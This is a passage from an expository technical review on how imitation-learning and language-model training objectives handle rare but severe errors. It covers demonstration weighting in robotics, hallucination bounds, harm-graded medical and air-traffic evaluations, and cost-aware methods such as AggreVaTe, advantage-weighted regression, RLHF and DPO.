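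Parekh and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that picks up a block from the left, middle or right of a table. They started with 21 demonstrations for each position, then cut one position to 9 and raised the others to 27. Success at the position with fewer demonstrations fell significantly in all three cases. Repeating the 9 demonstrations until the positions had equal weight worked about as well as collecting balanced data, except on the right, where a switch often got in the arm's way. There the robot needed more varied demonstrations than the 9 it had.

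Equal weights don't account for some behaviors being harder to learn. A method called Remix adjusts for difficulty by comparing the policy's loss on each behavior with that of a reference policy, then raising the weight where the policy is furthest behind. This can put too much weight on bad demonstrations, because they can also be hard to fit. In a test with 60 good demonstrations of picking up the block and 30 poor ones, Remix gave the poor ones 53% of the weight, although they were only a third of the data. The resulting policy did worse than one trained without reweighting.

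Parekh and colleagues' method estimates the lowest loss a policy could reach on each group of demonstrations, then compares the current loss with that estimate. It gave the poor demonstrations only 6% of the weight and did significantly better than Remix at two of the three block positions. In a second pair of tasks, opening a drawer and moving a slider, the differences between methods were not significant.

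None of these methods measures how serious a mistake is. Parekh and colleagues compare throwing a ball at a moving target with dropping one into a large bin. The throw takes more practice and tolerates less error, so a robot that imitates both equally well can still fail more often at the throw. Success rates also leave out harm. After a missed throw, someone may only have to fetch the ball, but a robot that drops a bottle of acid beside the bin may hurt someone, even if that task is common and easy.

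### Risky demonstrations

The weights discussed so far mostly make the imitator copy some moments more carefully, but it should copy less when the demonstrator was behaving dangerously. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) addresses this with a small set of recordings that someone has labeled as risky and a larger unlabeled set that mixes safe and risky behavior. For a car, the risky set might contain drives in which it ran red lights or came too close to other vehicles.

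Each label applies to a whole trajectory and doesn't mark which moment was dangerous. SafeMIL learns a cost between 0 and 1 for every state-action pair by comparing groups of trajectories. It trains the cost function to give a group from the risky set a higher average total cost than a group from the unlabeled set. Using groups makes the comparison more reliable. If 10% of the unlabeled trajectories are safe, one drawn at random has a 10% chance of being safe, but a group of 64 has a 1 − 0.9⁶⁴ = 99.9% chance of including at least one safe trajectory.

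Behavior cloning on the unlabeled set then gives each trajectory the weight

weight = e^(−total learned cost / β)

where a smaller β penalizes risk more strongly. With β = 5, a trajectory with a learned cost of 5 gets a weight of 0.37, and one with a cost of 20 gets 0.02.

Burnwal and colleagues tested SafeMIL on six simulated tasks, using 50 risky and 200 unlabeled trajectories for each. In the three tasks with a speed limit, SafeMIL's policies were safer than those of the other imitation methods, without giving up reward. In the three navigation tasks with hazards to avoid, it did best on one and was competitive on the other two, though another method that learns a reward function was safer on one of those two.

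SafeMIL targets errors inherited from the demonstrator, while SCRIM targets the errors that remain when a policy copies the demonstrator imperfectly. The two kinds of weight can conflict. Suppose a driver skids and then steers skillfully back into the lane. A risk score could lower the weight of the whole recording, including the recovery. SCRIM could raise the weight of the recovery, because a small steering error there might cause a crash.

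A high SCRIM score can also point to a poor demonstration. Ciftci and colleagues found that one demonstration with a high average score ended with a cube barely balanced on the edge of another. Copying that demonstration more precisely might keep the cube from falling, but would also teach the robot to leave cubes on the edge. An engineer would want to check why a state is critical before giving it more weight.

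| Source of weights | What it measures | Information needed beyond the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| SCRIM | How much a small error can raise the chance of failure | Trial runs and a record of which succeeded |
| Keyframes | How poorly past actions predict the next one | None |
| Equal weight per behavior | Rarity | Labels for each behavior |
| Remix | Loss above that of a reference policy | Labels for each group of demonstrations |
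| SafeMIL | Resemblance to trajectories labeled risky | Examples of risky behavior |

### Average error and actual performance

Engineers often choose between policies by their average error on recordings held back from training. Like the training objective, this average doesn't account for which mistakes matter most. In Wen and colleagues' tests with a speed reading, the policy trained with keyframe weights had a slightly higher average error on held-out recordings than the policy trained on the same frames without weights, but it completed more drives. It was more accurate at the keyframes and slightly less accurate on other frames.

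*Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well average error predicts success by comparing 27 policies for a simulated robot arm across 49 tasks. If policies with lower error were always more successful, the rank correlation between error and success rate would be −1. For ordinary squared error, it was −0.61. The policy with the lowest error had a success rate 42.5 percentage points below that of the most successful policy.

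Their alternative measures error only during *critical intervals*. An AI model that can interpret video marks the moments in each demonstration when the robot handles an object, needs precision near a target, or does something visibly difficult or risky. This restriction improved the correlation to −0.78. The full method, which also smooths predictions as the robot would in use and allows for small differences in timing, reached −0.87 and identified the best policy.

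The contrast was sharpest among five policies trained on different amounts of data. Policies with lower ordinary error tended to succeed less often, with a correlation of +0.90 between error and success. The full method's correlation was −0.70. Huang and colleagues also adjusted the ordinary error for the size of each action, but the correlation stayed at +0.90.

These intervals are much easier to obtain than SCRIM scores because nobody has to make a robot fail. They also don't have to be exact, since moving them by up to 40% of their length had little effect on the results. But Huang and colleagues use them only to compare finished policies, where ignoring the rest of the recording does no harm. Training a robot on the critical intervals alone could leave it unable to reach those moments, as happened with the weights that favored closeness to the object.

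The method was less reliable on a real arm. It ranked the policies perfectly for pouring water, both in new surroundings and with new objects. For unplugging a plug in new surroundings, its correlation was +0.40, no better than that of ordinary error. Different people had recorded the training and test demonstrations for that task, so a policy could get a high error for moving like the people it had learned from.

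## Severe errors in language models

A language model with a low average loss can still fail at a few critical tokens, just as a robot policy with a low average error can fail at a few critical moments. Changing one token can turn milligrams into grams or reverse an instruction. The evidence on such errors comes from pretrained models, models fine-tuned for one task, and the finished assistants that people use.

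### How an average hides a costly token

Engineers usually report a language model's loss as an average per token. A hospital note of 200 tokens might contain three that matter far more than the rest: a digit in a dose, the unit "mg", and the word "not" in "do not give penicillin". Model M has an average loss of 0.5 nats on the other 197 tokens and gives each critical token a probability of 99%. Model N's average loss on the ordinary tokens is 0.2% lower, but it gives each critical token a probability of only 95%.

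| | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss on 197 ordinary tokens (nats) | 98.50 | 98.30 |
| Total loss on 3 critical tokens (nats) | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Average loss per token (nats) | 0.4927 | 0.4923 |
| Chance of at least one critical error | 3.0% | 14.3% |

Model N has the better log loss even though it makes critical errors almost five times as often. A tiny improvement in predicting people's phrasing, spread over 197 tokens, outweighs a large decline on the other three.

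### Facts that the training text rarely contains

Pretrained models make false statements even when everything in their training text is true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why by comparing writing with the easier task of judging whether a text is valid.

Suppose there are V valid texts and E plausible but false ones. A judge sees a mixture in which half the texts come from the training distribution, which is all valid, and half are false texts picked at random. A language model can do the judging if we count a text as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E. If m is the share of texts it misjudges, then

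share of the model's own output that is false ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

Here δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total the training distribution gives them.

This holds because 2m is the share of false texts above the threshold plus the share of valid training text below it. Each false text above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/E, so the model produces these texts with a total probability at least as large as their share of the E false texts. The share of valid training text below the threshold is at most δ plus the total probability the model gives to texts below the threshold. Valid texts contribute at most V/E to that probability, and false texts contribute the rest.

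Log loss keeps δ small. If δ were large, one could lower the loss by multiplying the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by a constant, then rescaling so that all probabilities sum to 1. Any model flexible enough to make this adjustment will tend to do so during training.

No pattern connects people's names to their birthdays, so a language model can't work out a birthday that its training text never gives. It has still learned that people answer questions about birthdays with a date, so it gives one. Only one of the 365 possible dates is right, so its answer is almost always wrong.

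To estimate how often this happens, Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's. The share of items in a sample that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. The *singleton rate* is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer only once. With N examples and 364 wrong answers to each question, their theorem gives, with at least 99% probability,

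false answers ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

If the singleton rate is 20% and δ is zero, the model gives false answers at least 18.9% of the time when N is a billion and 7.7% when N is a million. Kalai and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can achieve an error rate close to the singleton rate, so the bound is nearly as high as it could be. Their result extends the earlier paper *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which left out the user's question and the option of answering "I don't know".

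Besides rare facts, false statements also come from models that are too simple for the task. A model that chooses each word from only the previous two can't determine whether "completely out of" should be followed by "her mind" or "his mind", so it is wrong at least half the time if both are equally common. Models also copy false statements from their training text.

The theorem counts every false statement equally, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not distinguish errors by size. A minor poet's birthday and a dangerous interaction between two seldom-used drugs are equally rare facts, but hardly anyone needs the birthday, while a mistake about the interaction could kill someone. A model will seldom get the usual dose of a common painkiller wrong, because it appears thousands of times in the training text, but a mistake there could also be fatal. The singleton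 rate can help predict where a pretrained model will make mistakes, but not which of them will do harm.

The bound also depends on calibration, which later training can change. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, according to OpenAI measurements that Kalai and colleagues reproduce. A finished assistant can therefore make fewer false statements than the minimum the bound sets for its pretrained version. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no false statements, though it would be useless and have an infinite forward KL from its training text.

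### Scoring "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models still give false answers after later training partly because most tests reward guessing. If a right answer scores 1 point and everything else scores 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

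They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and 9 points for 90%.

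This is another form of the cost threshold from classification, but it penalizes every wrong answer to a question equally. With a threshold of 75%, a model loses 3 points whether it doubles a dose or multiplies it by a hundred. Kalai and colleagues write that the ideal penalty might reflect real harm, but they consider this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. An evaluator who knew the stakes could still set a different threshold for each question, such as 50% for the poet's birthday and 99.9% for a drug dose. A model would then lose 999 points for a wrong dose.

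### Measuring consequences in air traffic control

In air traffic control, experts can say which details matter most. Controllers tell pilots when to climb, turn or land, and one wrong number can put two aircraft on the same path. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham et al., 2026) tested how well language models extract the important details from transcripts of these instructions. Five controllers annotated 500 utterances, marking each action and the details it depends on. In a separate survey, 40 controllers from China, Singapore and India rated, from 0 to 10, how serious it would be to miss or misinterpret each kind of detail.

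| Detail | Average severity rating | Weight in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 8.82 | 1.0 |
| Runway | 8.82 | 1.0 |
| Callsign of the aircraft | 8.78 | 1.0 |
| Heading | 7.15 | 0.8 |
| Condition, such as "after passing RIVER" | 5.10 | 0.5 |
| Radio frequency | 3.90 | 0.4 |
| Speed | 2.55 | 0.4 |

Chang and colleagues combine these weights in two ways. The *linear score* is the total weight of the details the model gets right, divided by the total weight of all the details. The *geometric score* is

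exp [ Σ w ln(m + 0.00001) / Σ w ]

where w is a detail's weight and m is 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if not. Since ln 1 is 0, the result is roughly 0.00001 raised to the power of the share of weight missed. If a model writes "descend flight level 250" when the controller said 240, it misses about 32% of the weight. The linear score is 0.68, which looks like a decent result, and the geometric score is 0.02. If it writes "singapore tower" instead of "singapore ground", the scores are 0.92 and 0.39.

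Controllers rated how well 200 model outputs preserved the meaning of the instruction. Their ratings correlated most strongly with the geometric score (0.68), followed by the linear score (0.59) and F1 (0.44), a standard measure that treats all details equally and penalizes both missing and invented ones.

GPT-5.4, the best of the eight models tested without examples, had an F1 of 0.737 and a geometric score of 0.541. Chang and colleagues conclude that ordinary scores overstate how reliable models are. But the gap between these two scores arises mainly because the geometric score drops sharply when any detail is missing, and very little of it comes from the severity ratings. GPT-5.4's linear score, which uses the same ratings, was 0.774, higher than its F1. When Chang and colleagues weighted every kind of detail equally, the model's geometric score hardly changed, at 0.530.

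The constant inside the logarithm determines how harshly the score penalizes an error. Replacing 0.00001 with 0.001 would raise the score for the wrong altitude from 0.02 to about 0.11. Chang and colleagues report that varying the constant left their scores unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with the formula.

### Raising the loss on critical details

Chang and colleagues also tested a training loss that reflects the consequences of errors. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 2,035 annotated instructions. One run used ordinary log loss. The other multiplied each token's loss by a weight, which was largest for altitudes, headings, callsigns and runways.

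| Measure on the 500 test instructions | Ordinary loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| F1, all details equal | 0.700 | 0.772 |
| Linear score | 0.746 | 0.805 |
| Geometric score | 0.515 | 0.686 |
| Instructions recovered completely | 39.6% | 58.4% |
| Headings recovered exactly | 20.8% | 67.7% |

Every overall measure improved, so the weights didn't obviously improve critical details at the expense of ordinary ones. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. The two runs shared a base model and training data, but the ordinary run went through the data twice and the weighted run three times. The extra training alone could have improved all these measures, including F1. The names of the saved models, "fast" for the ordinary run and "v3" for the weighted one, also suggest that the weighted run had more tuning. The effect of weights fades in large networks that train for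 much longer, but three passes are probably too few for that to happen here.

The jump in heading recall may partly reflect formatting. The annotators split "turn left heading two eight zero" into an action, "turn left", and a value, "heading two eight zero". Many models kept the whole phrase together, which counted as a missed heading. Chang and colleagues checked 93 instructions with a numerical heading and found that GPT-5.4, without fine-tuning, preserved the number in 86 of them. They didn't report this check for the fine-tuned models. Adding rules and worked examples to the prompt also raised exact heading recall across four models from 20.9% to 76.9%, with no training.

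These weights depend on the right answer, so they also change the ideal imitator, as the weights on the pharmacists' notes did. If a phrase could be either a callsign or filler, the weighted loss favors labeling it a callsign.

A second task produced a clear regression. Pilots repeat a controller's instructions back, and the model had to decide whether the repetition contained an error and how dangerous the error was. Chang and colleagues built 1,000 test cases and fine-tuned three models with extra weight on risk levels, error types and serious cases.

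| Model | Correct risk level: before | After | Risk underestimated: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33.0% | 93.0% | 24.0% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2% | 90.6% | 15.7% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.4% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 8.0% |

Llama became far more accurate overall, but it underestimated the danger more than twice as often as before. No run used the ordinary loss on this task, so the results don't show whether the weights limited this problem, caused it or had no effect.

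Two models with similar scores on extracting details can also differ greatly in how often they underestimate the risk. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-Plus had geometric scores of 0.338 and 0.343 without examples in the prompt, but GPT-4o-mini underestimated the risk in 45.9% of cases and Qwen-Plus in 4.9%.

### Severity weights for Arabic medical answers

Alansary, Mohamed and Hamdi (2026), in *Severity-Aware Weighted Loss for Arabic Medical Text Generation*, tried a simpler kind of weight. They fine-tuned ten small language models on 32,000 patients' questions and the answers that health professionals had given. A separate classifier read each question and estimated the probability that the case was non-critical, neutral or critical. Every token of the answer then got the same weight:

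weight = 0.5 × P(non-critical) + 1 × P(neutral) + 1.5 × P(critical)

This weight depends only on the patient's question, so it doesn't change the ideal imitator. It is also the same for every word in an answer, so "the" counts as much as a dose.

The weighted loss beat ordinary fine-tuning wherever Alansary and colleagues reported both. AraGPT2-Base scored 54.04% with no fine-tuning, 59.71% with ordinary fine-tuning and 66.14% with the weighted loss. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the figures were 57.83%, 57.96% and 66.86%.

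These results don't show that the models made fewer severe errors. Alansary and colleagues report one overall score per model, without naming the metric or separating critical cases from the rest. Nobody graded the answers for harm. A model could score higher overall by imitating the professionals' style more closely, even if its advice in emergencies stayed the same or got worse.

The weights may have been too weak to make a difference. The classifier was right only about 52% of the time, and in the paper's three sample cases it spread its probabilities almost evenly.

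| Patient's question | Non-critical | Neutral | Critical | Resulting weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lump in the neck | 32% | 32% | 36% | 1.02 |
| Swollen gums from tooth decay | 37% | 35% | 28% | 0.96 |
| Whether turmeric raises blood pressure | 35% | 36% | 29% | 0.97 |

The neck lump, which could be cancer, counts only 7% more than the swollen gums. If most cases are like these, the weighted loss is nearly the same as the ordinary loss, and it is unclear why scores would rise by as much as 9 points.

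Results from the other settings add to the doubt. Alansary and colleagues also tried a milder and a stronger version of the weights, and the version above sets each case's weight exactly halfway between the two. AraGPT2-Medium scored 60.48% with the mild weights, 67.18% with the middle ones and 60.55% with the strong ones. A gradual change in emphasis would not normally cause such a peak. Chance or some other difference between the training runs seems more likely, but the paper reports no margins of error or repeated runs that could confirm this.

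### Weights for informative or difficult tokens

Other methods also give tokens unequal weights, but for reasons unrelated to harm. Li, Larson and Leach (2026), in *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss*, favor tokens that are frequent in the current text but rare in others. They multiply the number of times a token appears in its own text by

ln [ (1 + N) / (1 + d) ] + 1

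where N is the number of recent texts and d is how many of them contain the token. The weights are then scaled to average 1.

Suppose "penicillin" appears in one of 128 recent texts and "not" appears in 100 of them. Before scaling, the factor is 5.2 for "penicillin" and 1.2 for "not". In "do not give penicillin", the drug's name therefore counts about four times as much as "not", which reverses the meaning of the instruction. Li and colleagues wanted to stop models from memorizing their training text, and the weighting makes sense for that purpose. The average length of the longest copied passage fell by 14% across five models when they trained a small set of added parameters, and by 58% when they trained all the parameters of the smallest model. Li and colleagues did not measure harmful errors.

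Li and colleagues also describe two methods that use a model's predictions to set the weights. Selective Language Modeling, used to train Rho-1, scores tokens with a reference model and trains only on those with high scores. MiLe Loss gives more weight to tokens where the model is uncertain, but a model can be certain about a dangerous mistake. If it gives the wrong dose "100" a probability of 99%, MiLe Loss would put little weight on that token, although this is the mistake a doctor would most want to correct.

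Weights can also emphasize a document's format. Some of the comparison methods in *POTracker* (Phan, Chinthavali and colleagues, 2026) put more weight on XML tags, the markup that lets computers read reports of power cuts. A broken tag can make a report unusable, so these weights do reflect the severity of one kind of error. But they give no extra weight to the number of customers without power.

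| Basis for the weight | Tokens that get more weight | Does the weight estimate harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers' severity ratings | Altitudes, runways, callsigns, headings | Yes, for each kind of detail |
| Severity of the patient's case | Every token in answers to urgent questions | Roughly, for the whole answer |
| Frequency in this text and others (TF-IDF) | Distinctive words | No |
| Scores from a reference model (Rho-1) | Tokens judged useful for training | No |
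| The model's uncertainty (MiLe Loss) | Tokens that are hard to predict | No |
| Markup | XML tags | Only for broken formatting |

A method that weights tokens by information or difficulty could still reduce severe errors if the tokens where mistakes matter most happened to be distinctive or hard to predict, but an experiment would have to measure severe errors to find out. The air traffic control and Arabic experiments, and those of Li and colleagues, all began with pretrained models, so they can't show what weighting tokens by the severity of errors would do during pretraining.

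### Clinical answers graded by harm

Medical researchers have started to grade fully trained AI assistants' answers by how much harm those answers could do. Most of these assistants were trained only partly to imitate people, so their errors can't be attributed to a matching objective alone. But the studies do show whether an assistant that performs well on average can still make severe mistakes.

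*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built from 100 cases in which a general doctor had asked a specialist for advice, plus 1,000 variants of them. Specialists and other physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or prescribing a drug, for benefit and harm. A mistake counted as severe only if all three physicians who rated the action agreed.

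Across 20 language models and 4 specialized clinical tools, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an essential test. Strict grading may explain part of that share, because the automatic grader often counted an action as missing when an answer only implied it.

Scoring "I don't know" as zero overlooks the harm that omissions can cause. Wu and colleagues calculated that giving no advice at all could cause severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any model they tested. A scoring rule for medicine would therefore need to penalize silence as well as wrong answers, and the penalty for silence would vary between patients.

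AI assistants used in real clinics can also score well on average while giving harmful advice. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a study of an AI assistant in sixteen Kenyan clinics. Its guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, yet it made actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of patient visits. Clinicians followed the harmful advice fully or partly in 59% of those visits, although a later review found that no patient was harmed as a result.

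*No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) summarizes a smaller test in which Draelos and colleagues put 222 patients' questions to four chatbots and found between 5% and 13% of the answers unsafe. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared models with physicians on decisions such as whether a patient needs to visit a clinic. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians on average, but the physicians stayed close to the ideal of little harm and few unnecessary visits or tests, while the models differed in how they balanced the two.

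### Whether severe errors fall as fast as average errors

If severe errors declined at the same rate as other errors, improving average performance would eventually deal with both. Two medical studies allow a rough comparison, and their results support different conclusions.

In *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation*, Masuda, Yatsushiro and colleagues (2026) had a neurosurgeon play the patient in ten simulated cases of stroke and related conditions. They tested nine models in October 2025 and nine newer ones in June 2026, counting mistakes that could directly threaten the patient's life. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) compared open-source models with the leading companies' most capable models on questions about eye disease.

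| Study | Comparison | Shortfall from a perfect score | More serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 2025 models to 2026 models | 51.3% to 30.5% (down 41%) | 14 to 3 life-threatening mistakes (down 79%) |
| Eye disease | Open-source to leading models | 19.5% to 12.0% (down 38%) | 45.0% to 33.2% of answers harmful (down 26%) |

In the stroke cases, life-threatening mistakes fell faster than the overall shortfall in score. The two measures overlap because a life-threatening mistake reduced the score for that half of the case to zero. The average score rose by 21 points, and the drop in life-threatening mistakes could explain up to 6 of them. The test was small, and the neurosurgeon who graded the answers knew which model had written them.

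In two of the three life-threatening mistakes that remained in 2026, the models prescribed a clot-dissolving drug at the dose used in Western countries instead of the Japanese dose. Masuda and colleagues note that English dominates the training data of language models, so the Western dose probably appears most often in it. A model that imitates the most common answer would repeat this mistake even if it had learned its training text perfectly.

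For eye disease, harmful answers fell more slowly than wrong ones. But "harmful" includes mild harm, and only 15.1% of the individual models' harmful answers were severe. The study doesn't break this figure down by type of model. Graders agreed only moderately on which answers were harmful, and less on how severe the harm was.

Sometimes severe errors already account for most of a model's average error. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tracked how documents deteriorated as models repeatedly edited them. Single steps that lowered a document's score by at least 10 points accounted for 80% to 98% of the total damage, depending on the model. On a task like this, a model can't improve its average much without making fewer large errors.

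Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, studied the mix of mild and severe errors directly. Wang put 10,000 factual questions to 21 open models, and other AI models graded each answer from 0 for correct to 4 for a confident fabrication. Wang then borrowed a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

number of errors of severity m or more = constant × 10^(−bm)

A lower b means a larger share of a model's errors are severe. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both answered 58.6% of the questions incorrectly, but b was 0.655 for DeepSeek and 1.122 for Ministral. Under the formula, each additional point of severity makes errors about 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek and 13 times rarer for Ministral.

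Wang also found that b tended to be lower in larger models, with a rank correlation of −0.56 between size and b. This would mean that severe errors fall more slowly than mild ones as models grow. But the result depends on the cutoff above which the formula is fitted. The −0.56 comes from choosing a cutoff separately for each model. With a cutoff of 0.5 for every model, the correlation becomes +0.79. Human graders' scores gave a stronger negative correlation, −0.86, but the graders rated only about 35 answers per model, which is very few for measuring rare errors.

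Even a reliable b would measure only the mix of errors, not how often a model makes severe ones. Suppose a small model is wrong 60% of the time and 6% of its errors are severe, while a large model is wrong 30% of the time and 10% of its errors are severe. The large model has the worse mix but makes severe errors on fewer questions, 3% compared with 3.6%.

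## Cost feedback and cost-aware choice of outputs

Fixed weights on demonstrations don't distinguish an overdose from a rewording. To distinguish them, a method has to score actions that the demonstrator didn't take, either during training or afterward, when a program chooses which output to use.

### Corrections without costs

DAgger partly solves this problem by collecting the demonstrator's corrections in the states that the imitator reaches. Ross and colleagues tested it on a racing game, where a person gave the corrections, and on Super Mario Bros., where a planning program did. Corrections from people are hard to get because, as Spencer and colleagues point out, a person must supply them quickly and without feeling the effects of their own commands.

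The corrections also don't show how bad each mistake is. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of a car learning to drive near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the demonstrator steers straight ahead, which is easy to copy. Suppose a drive has 100 steps. A car that drives off the cliff at the first step and then agrees with the demonstrator makes one mistake, while a car that stays on the road but disagrees 5% of the time makes five. DAgger counts every mistake equally, so it could prefer the car that drives off the cliff.

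### AggreVaTe

Ross and Bagnell's alternative, AggreVaTe, measures what each action leads to. After a first round in which the demonstrator performs the task up to the random step, each round works as follows:

1. The imitator performs the task until a randomly chosen step.
2. The algorithm tries an action there, which it may pick at random.
3. The demonstrator takes over until the end, and the algorithm records the cost-to-go.
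4. The algorithm adds the state, action and cost to its dataset and trains a new policy on everything collected so far.

The new policy is a cost-sensitive classifier, trained to choose the action with the lowest cost-to-go in each state. One way to build it is to train a model to predict the cost-to-go of every action, then choose the action with the lowest prediction.

In the parcel drone example, DAgger would record only that the demonstrator charges the battery before takeoff. AggreVaTe would sometimes make the drone leave without charging, hand control to the demonstrator, and record a cost of 1,000 when the drone fell into the sea. If a small model could learn only two of the three steps, training with AggreVaTe would favor charging over loading, while training with DAgger would not.

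Ross and Bagnell prove that with enough rounds and data,

excess expected cost ≤ T × (average rise in cost-to-go per step)

where the average is for the best policy the imitator can represent, on the states collected in training. This follows from the performance difference lemma. For a drone that makes each mistake 1% of the time, the right-hand side is 10.03, the drone's actual excess. DAgger's bound uses the worst possible rise for every mistake, which gives 3 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 30.

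Getting enough data can be difficult because each run reveals the cost of only one action. If the algorithm explores at random and predicts costs by regression, the guarantee depends on the square root of the regression error, so a tenfold better guarantee requires a hundredfold smaller error. Observing the cost of a crash also requires letting the drone crash, at least in a simulator. Ross and Bagnell suggest that even a crude estimate of the cost-to-go could help, and the demonstrator could supply one without a crash.

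AggreVaTe can also fail when the demonstrator is much more skilled than the imitator. In another of Ross and Bagnell's examples, a short road runs between two cliffs and a longer road is safe. Suppose the demonstrator's total cost is 10 on the short road and 30 on the long one. The imitator could also achieve 30 on the long road, but its expected cost on the short road is 210 because it sometimes falls off. AggreVaTe trains the imitator to take the short road because the recorded costs are measured with the demonstrator driving the rest of the way. An older method, SEARN, can avoid this by measuring the cost-to-go under the current imitator, but Ross and Bagnell say the extra runs can be impractical.

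### Advantage-weighted regression

If the recordings already include outcomes, an imitator can learn from them without trying new actions. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, train a policy by log loss and give each recorded action the weight

weight = e^(A / β)

The *advantage* A is how much better things went after the action than they usually go from that state. The temperature β controls how strongly the weights favor good actions.

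The formula comes from a trade-off between improving on the data and staying close to it. In a single state, let μ be the distribution of recorded actions and π the new policy. The goal is to maximize

Σ π(a) A(a) − β × KL(π ‖ μ)

The expression equals β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*), where π*(a) = μ(a) e^(A(a)/β) / Z and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. It is therefore highest when π = π*. Training then fits a network to π* by minimizing forward KL, which is the same as minimizing log loss with the weights above.

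Suppose the doctor writes the overdose once in every 1,000 prescriptions and the records include the harm. The average cost is 1, so the advantage is +1 for the right dose and −999 for the overdose. With β = 200, the ideal imitator writes the overdose only once in about 148,000 prescriptions, so the method can remove much of the inherited error.

This weighting helps much less with mistakes that aren't in the records. If the doctor never writes the overdose, the records contain only good outcomes, every weight is about 1, and imitators A and B still get the same loss. Even when a disaster is recorded, its weight can't go below zero, and a weight of zero has the same effect as deleting the record. The loss then discourages the overdose only by rewarding other answers, just as it discourages a harmless phrase the doctor never used.

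Peng and colleagues' full algorithm also lets the current policy act and adds the results to the data, so the policy's own mistakes can enter the data and get low weights. This doesn't happen when the algorithm learns from a fixed dataset. They also cap very large weights to keep training stable.

Weighting actions by their advantage instead of their total outcome gives more weight to the right action in an emergency. Suppose the right action in an emergency still costs 500 and the wrong one 1,000, while routine actions cost nothing. An earlier method weights actions by their total outcome, so with β = 200 the right emergency action gets a weight of only 0.08, compared with 1 for routine actions. If the records contain the two emergency actions equally often, weighting by advantage gives the right one 3.5 and the wrong one 0.29. Peng and colleagues found that switching to the advantage substantially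 improved results in their experiments.

SafeMIL's weights have the same exponential form. Burnwal and colleagues report that its median safety across all their tasks was 3.7 times better than the best competing method's.

### What comparisons between answers record

Reinforcement learning from human feedback scores outputs that the imitator produces itself, so it can penalize mistakes nobody demonstrated. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then trains to maximize

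average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ imitator)

where the imitator is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. By the same algebra as before, the ideal model gives each answer a probability proportional to the imitator's probability times e^(reward/β).

Imitator B writes the overdose 1% of the time, which gives it an expected cost of 10. With β = 1, if the overdose's reward is 5 points below the right dose's, its rate falls to 0.007% and the expected cost to 0.07. If the gap is 1 point, the rate falls only to 0.37% and the expected cost to 3.7. The expected cost therefore depends heavily on the size of the gap, but a comparison records only which answer someone preferred.

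Reward models usually infer the gap with the *Bradley-Terry model*, as Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, explain:

chance of preferring answer 1 = σ(reward 1 − reward 2), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Solving for the gap gives the logarithm of the odds that people prefer answer 1. It measures how consistently they prefer it, which may have little to do with how much harm answer 2 would do. Suppose graders almost always notice a spelling mistake but one in five misses an extra zero in a dose:

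| Flaw | Graders who prefer the correct answer | Reward gap | Rate before training | Ideal rate after training, with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistake | 99% | 4.6 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Tenfold overdose | 80% | 1.4 | 1% | 0.25% |

People may agree more readily about serious mistakes. The gap would then carry some information about severity, but only for mistakes they notice. The KL penalty doesn't solve the problem either, because a small reverse KL can allow large expected harm when costs are heavy-tailed.

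### Severity margins

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The DPO loss for one pair is −ln σ(βΔ), where Δ is the increase, since the start of training, in the log of the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's.

Since the loss depends on improvement over the starting model, it can be low while the model is still more likely to give the worse answer. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) shows that this can happen when the starting model is more likely to give that answer. Suppose a model initially gives the right dose with probability 1% and an overdose with probability 90%, and training changes these to 10% and 45%. With β = 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.05, although the model still gives the overdose 4.5 times as often as the right dose.

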